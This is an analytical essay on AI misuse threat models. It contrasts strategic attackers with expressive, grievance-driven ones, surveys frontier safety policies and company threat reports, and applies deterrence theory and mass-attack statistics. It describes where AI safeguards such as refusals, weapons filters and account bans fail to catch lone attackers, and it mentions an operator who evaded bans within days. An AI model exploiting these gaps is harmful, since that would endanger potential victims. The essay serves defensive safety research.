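# Threat models for expressive and grievance-driven attackers who use AI tools

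## Strategic and expressive attackers

Companies that build AI systems try to prevent harmful use by training chatbots to refuse certain requests, running automated filters over conversations, closing accounts and occasionally calling the police. A company's choice of measures, and where it applies them, depends on its threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, with what means, and which safeguards would stop them. The term comes from computer security, where engineers try to work out what an intruder wants and can do before deciding how to defend a system.

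Suppose an AI company worries about a small group that hopes to use a chemical weapon to extort a concession from a government. The group has money and patience but no chemist, and the company's staff think a chatbot could fill that gap. They call this uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system. So they train the chatbot to refuse technical questions about such weapons, and they build a filter to catch the same questions in disguise. Another user has lost his job, owns a gun, and intends to kill his former colleagues and die in the attempt. He spends his evenings telling the chatbot how they humiliated him. The filter works as designed but doesn't flag his conversations, because he never asks about chemistry.

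The group is a strategic attacker, which means it uses violence to reach a further goal and weighs the drawbacks of violence against that goal. The man with the gun is an expressive attacker, because the violence itself, or the attention it brings, is a large part of what he wants.

### Violence as a means and violence as an end

The distinction goes back at least to 1967, when the American sociologist William Chambliss published an article in the *Wisconsin Law Review* on why legal punishment deters some crimes better than others. *Deterrence of Crime*, a paper Thomas and Williams first presented in 1973, sets out his argument and tries to improve it. Chambliss called an act instrumental if it is mainly a means to an end, as most theft is, and expressive if it is an end in itself, as in a crime of passion. He also separated people committed to crime as a way of life from those who are not.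 He concluded that punishment works best on instrumental offences and worst on expressive ones, whatever the offender's commitment to crime. A burglar who expects prison can look for money elsewhere, but a person who lashes out in rage has no such substitute.

Thomas and Williams kept Chambliss's distinction between instrumental and expressive crimes but redefined commitment. Chambliss considered most murderers to have low commitment because they do not live by crime. Thomas and Williams thought it more useful to ask how committed a person is to the particular act: how strongly he feels about it, how far he prefers it to his alternatives, and how closely it is tied to his idea of himself. By this definition, many murders are both expressive and high in commitment, which they predicted would be the hardest combination to deter.

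Thomas and Williams had no data on commitment, so they tested only the part of Chambliss's claim about expressive crimes. They asked 100 undergraduates and some of their colleagues to judge how expressive six crimes are, from homicide to burglary, and compared the ranking with four earlier studies of how closely each crime's rate followed the likelihood of imprisonment. In three of the comparisons, the rates of more expressive crimes tended to follow the likelihood of imprisonment less closely, with rank correlations between −0.64 and −0.76. The fourth showed almost no correlation (−0.04), but Thomas and Williams doubted that study's statistics. With only five or six crimes to rank, none of these correlations would pass a conventional significance test. The results are mostly in the direction Chambliss predicted, but there is too little data to estimate the size of the difference.

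The idea also carries over imperfectly to mass violence. A crime of passion is sudden, but "expressive" describes why a person attacks, and expressive attacks are often planned. The FBI found planning and preparation in nearly 68% of the "active shooter" incidents it identified in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a summary for water utilities. The planned attacks accounted for 76% of the casualties, according to the security firm TAL Global's *FBI Active Shooter Report 2025*. In Pirkkala, Finland, a sixteen-year-old prepared for six months, using ChatGPT during that time, before stabbing three classmates. Varga's *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) groups the case with several others from 2025 and 2026. Thomas and Williams's version of commitment fits such people better than the crime of passion does, since an attack that someone has spent six months preparing probably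 matters a great deal to his idea of himself.

An attacker can have both strategic and expressive motives. On New Year's Day 2025, a decorated US Army Special Forces soldier who had used ChatGPT beforehand blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself just before the explosion and killed no one else. In notes that the police later released, he made political complaints and called the act a wake-up call to the country, which sounds strategic because he wanted an audience to act. He also wrote about comrades he had lost and about relieving himself of the burden of the lives he had taken, a relief that no political concession could have given him. The threat of prison would probably not have deterred him, but he still needed materials, information and a vehicle, which he rented days earlier and drove from Colorado. Someone might have stopped him from getting any of these.

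### The kinds of attacker

The people at issue fall into several groups, and the groups overlap.

Suicidal mass shooters are the most familiar example. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) covers all 20 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States in 2025. All were male, aged 16 to 77, and acted alone. Twelve died, five by suicide and seven killed by police, and police took the other eight into custody. These outcomes are only a rough guide to what the attackers wanted, because some attackers shot by police hoped to be shot while others hoped to escape, and some who surrender may have expected to die.

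Other lone actors build a cause from incompatible ideas, taking an enemy from one movement and a slogan or a hero from its opposite. British officials have called such ideologies "mixed, unstable or unclear". Often a grievance connects the ideas, a felt injustice for which the person blames particular people, a group or society. Such an attacker may issue demands and look strategic, but no organisation directs him, and it can be hard to say what outcome would count as success. He is also difficult for counterterrorism, because its usual methods work best when extremists talk to one another. Varga's list of these methods includes intercepting communications, monitoring social media and running informants.

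A third group needs hardly any cause for violence. Its members gather in online communities that collect footage of killings and admire past killers. In 2025, US prosecutors began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people they describe as driven by hatred of society and a wish to bring about its collapse. Many of these attackers seem to value the cruelty, and the standing it earns them among their peers, much more than society's collapse. Taken literally, the wish for collapse would make them strategic, but stabbing a stranger does nothing to achieve it.

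People who act on delusions upset the distinction from the other side. Someone who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, and who attacks them first, is reasoning from means to end; the end rests on something false. Punishment may weigh little with him because he thinks that he is about to die anyway. The man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen had exchanged roughly five thousand messages with a companion chatbot that he treated as a partner, Varga notes. The judge who sentenced him found that he had been psychotic at the time. He had also prepared for months, and he spoke of avenging a colonial massacre, so delusion, grievance and planning were all present in one person. (Most people who have delusions never attack anyone.)

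### How often such attacks happen

The count that comes closest to the attackers described here is from the Regional Gun Violence Research Consortium, a group of American researchers that includes Schildkraut and colleagues. It covers shootings with multiple victims in a public or populated place, where the shooter chose the people or location at random or for symbolic value, and it excludes gang violence and terrorism. By that definition, the United States had 20 mass public shootings in 2025, in which 36 people died and 97 were injured. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018), updated in October 2026 from the same data, lists 518 since 1966, with 1,745 deaths, or 3.4 per attack.

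Other organizations use different criteria. The Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit, counts any incident in which four or more people are shot, not including the shooter, even if it happens in a gang fight or at home. *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026), written for CNN, reports its totals. The FBI counts incidents in which someone with a gun tries to kill people in a populated place, even if nobody dies, and excludes gang, drug and domestic violence. The Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University keep a database of mass killings, in which four or more people, not including the killer, die within 24 hours, by any weapon and in any place. MPR News' *Mass killings in 2025 in the U.S. hit the lowest level* (2025) reported the database's count in early December, and NTD's *US Mass Killings in 2025 Drop to Lowest Level* reported the death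 toll.

| What is counted | US incidents in 2025 | People killed | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive: mass shootings | 407 | – | Boschma and colleagues |
| FBI: active shooter incidents | 34 | – | WaterISAC |
| Research consortium: mass public shootings | 20 | 36 | Schildkraut and colleagues |
| AP, USA Today and Northeastern: mass killings | 17 by early December | at least 81 | MPR News, NTD |

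The list with the fewest incidents has more than twice as many deaths as the consortium's, partly because it counts only incidents with at least four deaths and partly because it includes family killings, fires and vehicle attacks. James Alan Fox, the criminologist who manages the list, says in Northeastern Global News' *Mass killings hit a 20-year low in US, Northeastern data shows* (2025) that almost half the cases happen in private homes.

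In August 2025, a gunman fired on schoolchildren at a morning service at Annunciation Catholic School in Minneapolis, killing two people and wounding 27. The attack had more casualties than any other on the consortium's list, but under the rules it does not count as a mass killing. The FBI did not class it as a school attack either. Riedman, who created a database of school shootings, criticizes that decision in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*. Using the FBI's own definition, Riedman found eight attacks that year at American schools below college level. The FBI listed four school attacks, two of them on college campuses. Riedman blames politics, but the difference in counts cannot show why the FBI's staff made their choices.

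The other case is the New Year's attack in New Orleans, where a man drove into a crowd on Bourbon Street, killing 14 people, and then opened fire. It was the deadliest mass killing of the year in the Northeastern database. The consortium's data lists it as a shooting with five people wounded and none dead, because its researchers count only victims of gunfire. NTD calls the driver a terrorist, and the consortium's definition excludes terrorism, so the attack's inclusion suggests that sorting attackers by motive takes a lot of judgement.

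Trends also depend on the definition. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States 2024* (2025) recorded 24 incidents. The FBI's count rose by 42% in 2025 but stayed below the five-year average of 43. Mass killings fell by roughly 24% that year, to their lowest level since 2006. Fox warns against reading much into such changes, because the count of something that happens only a few dozen times a year can vary widely by chance.

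These attacks are unusually frequent in the United States, but they also happen in other countries. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Introducing the Global Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2026) cites 109 public mass shootings with at least four deaths in the United States between 2000 and 2022, compared with a total of 35 across 35 comparable countries. The number in those countries doubled from the first half of the period to the second.

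Even in the United States, mass shootings account for a small share of gun deaths. Around 44,000 people there died of gun injuries in 2024, including suicides, according to Gramlich (2026), in *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S*. Fox puts mass shootings with four or more deaths at about 1% of gun deaths, but that percentage fits his own figures better as a share of gun homicides. He gives 100 to 200 mass shooting victims in a typical year and roughly 17,000 gun homicides.

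None of the four American counts sorts attackers into strategic and expressive. The consortium's exclusions remove many strategic attackers. Three of the four counts cover only guns, so they would miss the Las Vegas bomb and any American attack like the stabbing in Pirkkala. The figures show that public mass attacks are rare and recur every year, but they cannot show what share of attackers saw violence as an end in itself.

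### What this means for a threat model

Varga thinks most analyses of AI misuse assume one kind of attacker, someone who already intends harm and uses AI to carry it out. On that assumption, defenders try to detect the misuse, disrupt the person and harden the system. Varga argues that long, agreeable conversations with a chatbot may also help form the intention in a user who had none at the start. This argument calls for caution, because Varga founded a company that developed a system to monitor such conversations, and concedes that the recent cases do not prove a single causal pathway. But Varga can be right that the assumed attacker is too narrow even if chatbots never radicalise anyone, because a person may arrive with a fully formed grievance and still look nothing like the attacker the safeguards' designers had in mind.

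Some safeguards work regardless of the attacker's motive. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon withholds that information from both an extortionist and someone who expects to die in the attack. Other safeguards rely more on the assumption that the attacker is strategic. The prospect of a police investigation does little to deter someone who has planned his own death, and a filter built to recognise weapons science will miss weeks of talk about humiliation, even when it includes the disclosures that sometimes precede an attack. A company that has prepared mainly for strategic attackers may therefore have protected the public from expressive attackers as well, or it may have done almost nothing to stop them.

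## What AI developers assume about attackers

AI companies describe the attackers they are preparing for in documents called frontier safety policies. They also explain how they will test their most capable models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find one. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards, restrict access to verified users or not release a model if it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The practice spread after an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a policy in 2025.

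### The attackers in the policies

For a master's degree at Tsinghua University, James Zhang examined the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). The survey covers two dangers: offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, Zhang copied out every phrase in which a company describes the people who might cause it.

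Most of the phrases developers use to describe attackers concern skill, resources or numbers. For weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and Anthropic to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", while Microsoft considers people with anything from a general science education to a doctorate in the field. Magic, a start-up, gives the most exact description, of a hacker who is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a $1 million computing budget. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker for weapons or hacking.

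Zhang mainly objects to vague descriptions of attackers. If a company doesn't define "well-resourced" or "low-skilled", nobody can check whether its tests resemble the attacker it fears. Two companies may also seem to measure the same risk while imagining different attackers.

A few of the phrases hint at a motive. OpenAI mentions "terrorists" and "professional hackers", which suggests a political motive for the first and a financial one for the second. Meta wants its testers to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to consider what an attack would cost them, which comes close to describing a strategic attacker. Anthropic writes of threat actors "not bound by a credible governance regime", which probably means states or organisations beyond the reach of regulators rather than individuals who expect to die before anyone can charge them. None of the phrases in Zhang's table concerns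 whether the attacker fears prison, wants fame or hopes to survive.

Developers seldom write that an attacker weighs effort and risk against a goal. They mostly leave out the attacker's motives, and a "basic technical background" could describe an extortionist or someone with a grudge. The criticism that developers think too much about strategic attackers is therefore only partly right.

The policies tilt towards strategic attackers mainly because of the dangers they cover. Nearly all set thresholds for mass-casualty weapons and hacking, where expertise, money and collaborators can make a great difference. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A man who intends to shoot his former colleagues with a gun he already owns has no effect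 on whether a model reaches such a threshold, however dangerous he is. Zhang's survey covers only the passages on weapons and hacking in one kind of document, so it cannot show how companies think about him.

### A standard profile without a motive

To make the descriptions comparable, Zhang proposes that developers rate every imagined attacker on six attributes. Each has four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
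|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing AI products | Extends what experts thought AI models could do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant to the attack | Has mastered the field and innovates in it |
| Organizational capacity | Works alone or with up to three others | Belongs to an institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Uses what anyone can get | Runs large, permanent facilities |
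| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The scales start low enough to include the people who commit most mass attacks. Zhang based the financial tiers on what attackers have spent, from at most $75 for the stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 to about $69 million for a Japanese cult's sarin programme. Zhang based the time tiers on 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. Planning took no more than 20 days in about a quarter of these cases and more than 285 days in another quarter. The boy who stabbed three classmates in Pirkkala would score at or near the bottom for organisation, infrastructure and money, and near the top for time.

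Zhang's profile doesn't include an attacker's motive, so an extortionist and a grievance-driven attacker with the same knife and the same patience would get the same scores. The method Zhang used requires every attribute to serve a single starting idea. Zhang chose "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries" in causing harm with AI, which excludes motive because it is not a capacity.

Motives do reappear in Zhang's two examples. One is an "ideologically committed" graduate microbiologist who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and has pursued the plan for months. The other is a group of five criminals who want money quickly, so Zhang gives them a short time horizon. But motive isn't part of any of the six scores. If the microbiologist instead wanted revenge on a supervisor and worked on the plan for just as long, the scores would stay the same,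 but the likely victims would be a department rather than a population, and colleagues might notice different warning signs.

Time horizon is the attribute closest to motive, because how long someone keeps at a plan depends partly on how much it matters to him. Zhang treats time as a resource that lets an attacker learn and recover from failures. Thomas and Williams would have seen some of that time as commitment, which they expected to make a person harder to deter.

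Other researchers include motive in their threat models. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on people who might secretly plant hidden loyalties in AI models, has a table of each attacker's possible motivations and the consequences of being caught. For an insider at an AI company, it lists ideology, recruitment by a foreign power and personal grievance as possible motivations, and criminal prosecution as the consequence. The table leaves out how much the attacker would mind that consequence. The prospect of prosecution might deter a spy with a comfortable life to protect but not an employee consumed by hatred of his boss. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving defenders early access to AI for cybersecurity, also recommends estimating attackers' "motives, incentives, and capabilities". Threat modelling as a method allows developers to do this.

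### The attackers companies report catching

Besides the policies, which describe imagined attackers, companies publish threat reports about real ones. The attackers in OpenAI's reports are overwhelmingly strategic. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. It listed scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns and the use of AI by authoritarian governments.

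OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven cases: two scams based in Cambodia, a probable Chinese attempt to cultivate American officials and policy analysts, and four influence operations. One of the scams was a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the final payment they hoped to take from him. The staff had departments and supervisors, and one who gave his occupation as "scammer" asked for tax advice.

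The later cases below follow the same pattern, and none involves a lone person planning to kill. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations that probably came from China. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a Russian campaign built around a supposed Israeli think tank. In October, OpenAI banned one Russian and one Iranian group that used invented institutions or fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

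The reports show which attackers the investigators look for and choose to publicise. They can't show how many others there are, or whether staff elsewhere in the company deal with them. OpenAI's investigators look for patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges, and a network of scammers leaves a pattern across dozens of accounts, while a lone attacker may have only one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that the company picked the most notable and novel. The actors in its cases are mostly spies, criminals, spyware vendors and propagandists, along with some politically motivated individuals. It groups harms under seven headings, which include biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons but not violence by individual users.

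Anthropic also explains why its investigators don't rely on stated intentions. In biology, the same request can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and capable people know how to make their requests look harmless. Some may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its five biology cases meant any harm. It concludes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor.

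This is a sensible guide for a team that hunts for biological weapons programmes, but it could mislead if applied more widely. Someone who tells a chatbot that he wants to kill his classmates is probably unsophisticated too, but a knife attack doesn't require sophistication.

### Adding up the risk

How much a developer loses by leaving out motive depends on how much of the danger comes from each kind of attacker. One way to estimate this is to divide attackers into groups, calculate the expected deaths from each group, and add the results:

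expected deaths = sum over groups of (number of actors × chance that each attempts an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attack)

Nobody has reliable figures for these inputs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose twenty strategic groups might use a biological weapon and five hundred expressive individuals might attack a school or workplace. The chances are for a single year.

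| | Strategic groups | Expressive individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of an attempt | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Expected attempts | 0.2 | 100 |
| Expected successes | 0.004 | 50 |
| Expected deaths | 4,000 | 250 |

The strategic groups account for 94% of the expected deaths, but the expressive individuals make 99.8% of the attempts. The 4,000 is a long-run average. In about 996 years out of 1,000, the strategic groups would kill nobody, and expressive attackers would cause every death. By this arithmetic, a company that had prepared for strategic groups would be wrong to conclude from the attacks in the news that it had prepared for the wrong people.

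The ranking is uncertain, though. If a strategic group's chance of success were one in 800 instead of one in 50, the two groups would cause the same number of expected deaths. An estimate for an event that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of 16. The example also assumes that no expressive attacker could obtain a mass-casualty weapon.

Capability mostly affects the chance of success and the number of deaths, while motive most directly affects the chance of an attempt. Suppose a government raised the penalties for such attacks, and this halved the attempts by strategic groups but had no effect on people who expected to die. Expected deaths would fall from 4,250 to 2,250, but there would still be about a hundred attempts a year.

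Motive can affect the other inputs too. It influences the choice of target and therefore the number of deaths, since a man who blames his old school has no reason to attack a water supply. A determined attacker may try again after a failure, which raises his overall chance of success. If Varga is right that long conversations with a chatbot can help lead someone to decide to attack, even the number of actors depends partly on the product.

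A safeguard's value depends on how many deaths it prevents, so a company can't choose its next one from the totals alone. If the company already refuses most requests about biological weapons, an extra filter might lower the strategic groups' chance of success by only a fiftieth of its current value, saving an expected 80 lives. A measure that prevented half the expressive attempts would save 125. These numbers are invented, and others would favor the filter, but they show that an hour of work on the smaller risk can save more lives.

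Multiplying risk factors suits a forecast of deaths, but it can be a poor way to decide which users to investigate. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) instead added points to score 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They gave up to 35 points for the threat the actor posed, including how clear the actor's intent was and how skilled the actor seemed, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or possible impact.

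Traditional cybersecurity formulas multiply risk factors, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Their example is a beginner who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. He has no harmful intent, but a company would still want to know. The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone who clearly intends to kill but has asked for no technical help. Multiplying would give him a score of zero because the model contributed nothing, while adding would still give him some points for intent.

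### Whether developers should model motive

Developers have good reasons to leave motive out of a threat model. Before a release, the model has no public users whose motives the company could study, but staff can measure how much it helps people with a given level of skill, for instance by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. They can also hire biologists to play an expert attacker, but they can't hire people who want to die. The case for leaving motive out is even simpler for models that anyone can download and run, because the developer can't watch those users or close their accounts and must rely on what it did before the release.

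A refusal to explain how to make a weapon works whatever the user's motive, so the developer also doesn't need to distinguish vengeful novices from greedy ones. A system that tried to would make mistakes, and a skilled liar could exploit it. Finally, if the largest possible harms make up most of the total, as they do in the example, it makes sense to design the strictest safeguards around the people who could cause them.

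These arguments are convincing for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protection, which is the decision frontier safety policies mainly address. They are weaker after release, when the company must decide which users to watch, ban or report. A ban deprives the Cambodian scammers of income and forces them to rebuild their accounts, but it has little effect on someone who plans to die next week and may no longer need the chatbot.

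Attackers also differ in persistence, and expressive attackers are not always the more persistent ones. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models. The operator was back within days. A business with paying customers had a strong reason to return, whereas some people in a rage may calm down if something delays them. A developer would have to estimate persistence separately for each group, which it can't do if it groups attackers only by skill and money.

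Skill may also be a worse guide to risk than the policies suggest. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between the banned hackers' technical sophistication and the rest of their risk scores. Leaving sophistication out of the score barely changed the ranking of the 832 accounts. These findings may not hold for other attackers, because Anthropic had already caught these hackers and its own model, Claude, graded their sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. Still, they suggest that knowing how skilled someone is helps a developer rather little in judging how much an AI system adds to the danger.

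Developers should probably use different threat models for different decisions. A developer can ignore motive when it tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and consider it when it plans how to respond to users. The scoring system for hackers shows that a company can record intent at least roughly once it has conversations to read. But that system measures only how clear the intent is. Two users who made equally plain threats would get the same score for intent, even if one wanted a ransom and had something to gain by stopping, while the other wanted revenge and did not.

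## How deterrence works and where it fails

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to commit crimes much as they make other choices. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the original essay, he argues that people commit a crime if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker thought criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so he saw no need for a special psychology for them.

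### The attacker's calculation

Becker's offender gets an income from the crime whether or not anyone catches him. The income can be "psychic" as well as monetary, so it can include the satisfaction of revenge. If a court convicts him, he also pays a penalty, which Becker converts into money. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the calculation comes down to a subtraction:

expected gain = income − (chance of conviction × penalty)

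A mass attack needs a few more terms. The attacker's income has two parts, the value of the act to him (V) and the notoriety it brings (N), which matters most to those who want fame. He gets neither if the attack fails, so their sum has to be multiplied by his chance of carrying it out (q). Becker's formula has no such term, but Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, include one. In their rule, hijacking becomes more likely when the chance of success times the benefits exceeds the chance of failure times the costs. That makes punishment the consequence of failure. A school shooter can do everything he planned and still go to prison, so his chance of punishment (p) needs a separate term. The last two terms are the weight of the punishment to him (S) and the effort the attack takes (C). He attacks when

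q(V + N) > pS + C

Suppose V + N is 10, q is 0.8, p is 0.5 and C is 1. The numbers are invented and have no units.

| Attacker | Expected benefit, q(V + N) | Expected cost, pS + C | Does he attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads prison (S = 20) | 8 | 11 | No |
| Expects to die (S = 1) | 8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Expects to die, and punishment is certain if he lives (S = 1, p = 1) | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Expects to die, and the attack will probably fail (S = 1, q = 0.1) | 1 | 1.5 | No |

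The threat of prison stops the first man if its weight to him is more than 14. Even certain punishment makes little difference to the man who expects to die, but he gives up if his chance of success falls below 0.15.

Becker's theory can apply even to someone in a rage, because it doesn't require perfect knowledge or quick calculation. It is useful as long as people become less likely to act when their prospects get worse. It also allows the same punishment to be worse for some people than for others. Becker points out that a prison sentence is a greater loss to someone who could earn more outside. By the same reasoning, it is a very small loss to someone who doesn't expect to live long enough to serve it.

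A person is therefore hard to deter by punishment when S is low, and expressive motives don't guarantee a low S. A man who attacks in anger may still fear prison, and an organisation with a clear political goal may send someone who is willing to die.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, because only their product matters. Real offenders seem to respond much more to the chance. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's research review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

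Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. In California, people who risked 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not face that penalty. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The other two studies looked for a drop in offending when young people became old enough for the adult courts, and neither found one. Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence achieves little.

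The evidence that policing deters crime is stronger. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud, which depend less on visible police, changed less. In a later experiment, researchers randomly assigned some high-crime places to receive about twice as many patrols, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%.

One explanation for why the certainty of arrest is a powerful deterrent is that someone can lose his job and his family's respect just by being arrested, whatever the sentence. Someone who expects to die that day expects to escape those losses too. Nagin notes that certainty deters only if arrest has unpleasant consequences, and for this person it has hardly any.

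Police can deter crime by their presence as well as by arresting offenders afterwards. Nagin calls officers in the first role "sentinels" and thinks that most of the deterrent effect of policing comes from them. A sentinel makes arrest more likely, which matters only to someone who minds being arrested. He also stands between the attacker and the target, which could matter even to someone who plans to die. Nagin's evidence comes from ordinary crime, so it can't show how much sentinels deter such attackers.

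### Punishment and denial

Military strategists call these two effects deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial, traces the terms to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Punishment threatens an aggressor with losses greater than anything he could gain, while denial threatens to make the attack fail. In the formula, punishment raises pS, and denial lowers q or raises C.

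Denial can stop an attack even when it fails to deter the attacker, which the formula doesn't show. A threat of punishment is useless unless the attacker believes it and cares about it. A locked door works best if he hears about it and stays home, but it may still keep him out if he comes.

Hijackings offer an unusually good test of deterrence because the United States changed its defences abruptly. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* applied Becker's model to them. There were 124 hijackings or attempted hijackings of American aircraft between 1968 and 1972. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons, and there were 11 hijackings or attempts in the next four years.

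Punishment changed as well as searches. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, until then the hijackers' main destination, agreed to extradite or punish them. American courts had also become harsher, with sentences averaging almost 30 years between 1972 and 1974. Some people thought hijacking was a fad that had passed. Landes tested this by checking whether American rates of arrest and punishment also predicted hijackings in other countries, as they should have if their link to American hijackings were a coincidence, and found that they did not. This makes the fad an unlikely explanation for the whole decline, but it can't separate the effect of searches from that of punishment.

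Landes also found a hint that the new measures deterred disturbed people. Courts sent 15 of the 60 hijackers caught before 1973 to mental institutions, and 2 of the 12 caught afterwards. If the measures had deterred only sane people, the proportion sent to institutions should have risen. It fell, but the later group was so small that the drop could easily be due to chance.

Dugan and colleagues studied a much larger set of 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003, with especially complete data up to 1985. New attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. But when they separated hijackings by motive, the policies they examined had significantly reduced only the non-terrorist ones. This suggests that denial won't stop every attacker whom punishment fails to deter. The formula allows for this, since a large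 enough benefit can outweigh a poor chance of success. If V + N were 100 instead of 10, the man with a one-in-ten chance would attack, because his expected benefit of 10 would exceed the 1.5 weighing against it.

The chance of success also depends on the attacker's goal. The American aviation authority's definition, which Dugan and colleagues used, counts a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reach their destination and are not immediately killed or arrested. Under that definition, the attacks of 11 September 2001 would count as failures. A defender who similarly assumed that attackers want to get away might spend money on blocking the escape of a gunman who plans to die.

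### How many attackers expect to die

The best data on this come from the Violence Project, which records American shootings since 1966 in which someone killed at least four people in public. The National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) summarises its findings on 172 attackers up to 2019. Thirty per cent were suicidal before the shooting, and a further 39% during it. At the scene, 38.4% killed themselves and police killed another 20.3%. Together these make up nearly 59%, close to the proportion in the mass public shootings of 2025, in which twelve of the twenty attackers died. Among those who attacked schools, 92% were suicidal, but there were only about 13 of them.

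Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 of the same attackers in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*. They classed 53 as suicidal beforehand and another 68 as intending to die in the attack, and found no sign of either in 47. These labels are uncertain. The researchers used public sources and treated missing information as a "no", which would make suicidality look rarer than it was. But an attacker's death may have made it easier to conclude afterwards that he had wanted to die.

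Suicidality is less common among other killers. *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention* reports suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 30% of people suspected of mass homicide, against 6% of those suspected of killing one person. But two-thirds of those mass homicides took place entirely in private homes, which means many of the killers were probably quite unlike a man who opens fire in a school or a shopping centre.

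*Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* (Czeisler and Czeisler, 2026) found that American mass shootings and suicides both peak in early summer, within about ten days of each other, and took this as support for the idea that many mass shootings are "final acts". The support is weak because the paper's count of mass shootings includes gang fights, and gun violence of all kinds increases in summer. More usefully, the paper cites earlier research which found that only 12 of 175 people who attempted suicide during mass shootings between 1980 and 2019 survived.

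The threat of prison has little effect on an attacker who plans to die. He may not care about prison, in which case the severity of the punishment to him (S) is low. Or he may dread it so much that he would rather kill himself than go, in which case S is high but the probability of punishment (p) is low, because he intends to be dead before anyone can punish him.

For someone who wants the police to kill him, S could be negative. If it were −4 in the example, the expected cost would be 0.5 × −4 + 1, or −1. Stronger security would then make the attack more likely to fail, but it would also make the death he wants more likely.

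More than a quarter of the attackers whom Peterson, Erickson and colleagues classified showed no sign of being suicidal, and the threat of prison may influence people like them. The database would not include anyone whom that threat has already stopped.

### Armed guards in schools

An armed guard might attract any attackers who want to die. Peterson, Densley and Erickson raised this possibility in *Presence of Armed School Officials and Fatal and Nonfatal Gunshot Injuries* (2021), which examined 133 shootings and attempted shootings at American schools between 1980 and 2019. They included cases in which someone intentionally shot at least one person in a school building during the school day, or came heavily armed and intending to fire indiscriminately.

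A guard was present in 29 of the 123 cases where the researchers could determine this. After adjusting for differences such as school type, region, number of attackers and weapons, they found that the death rate was about three times as high where there was a guard. The estimated ratio was 2.96 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 6.13) in the article's table, though its text gives 2.83. For injuries, the ratio was 1.21, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.11, which is compatible with either a reduction or an increase.

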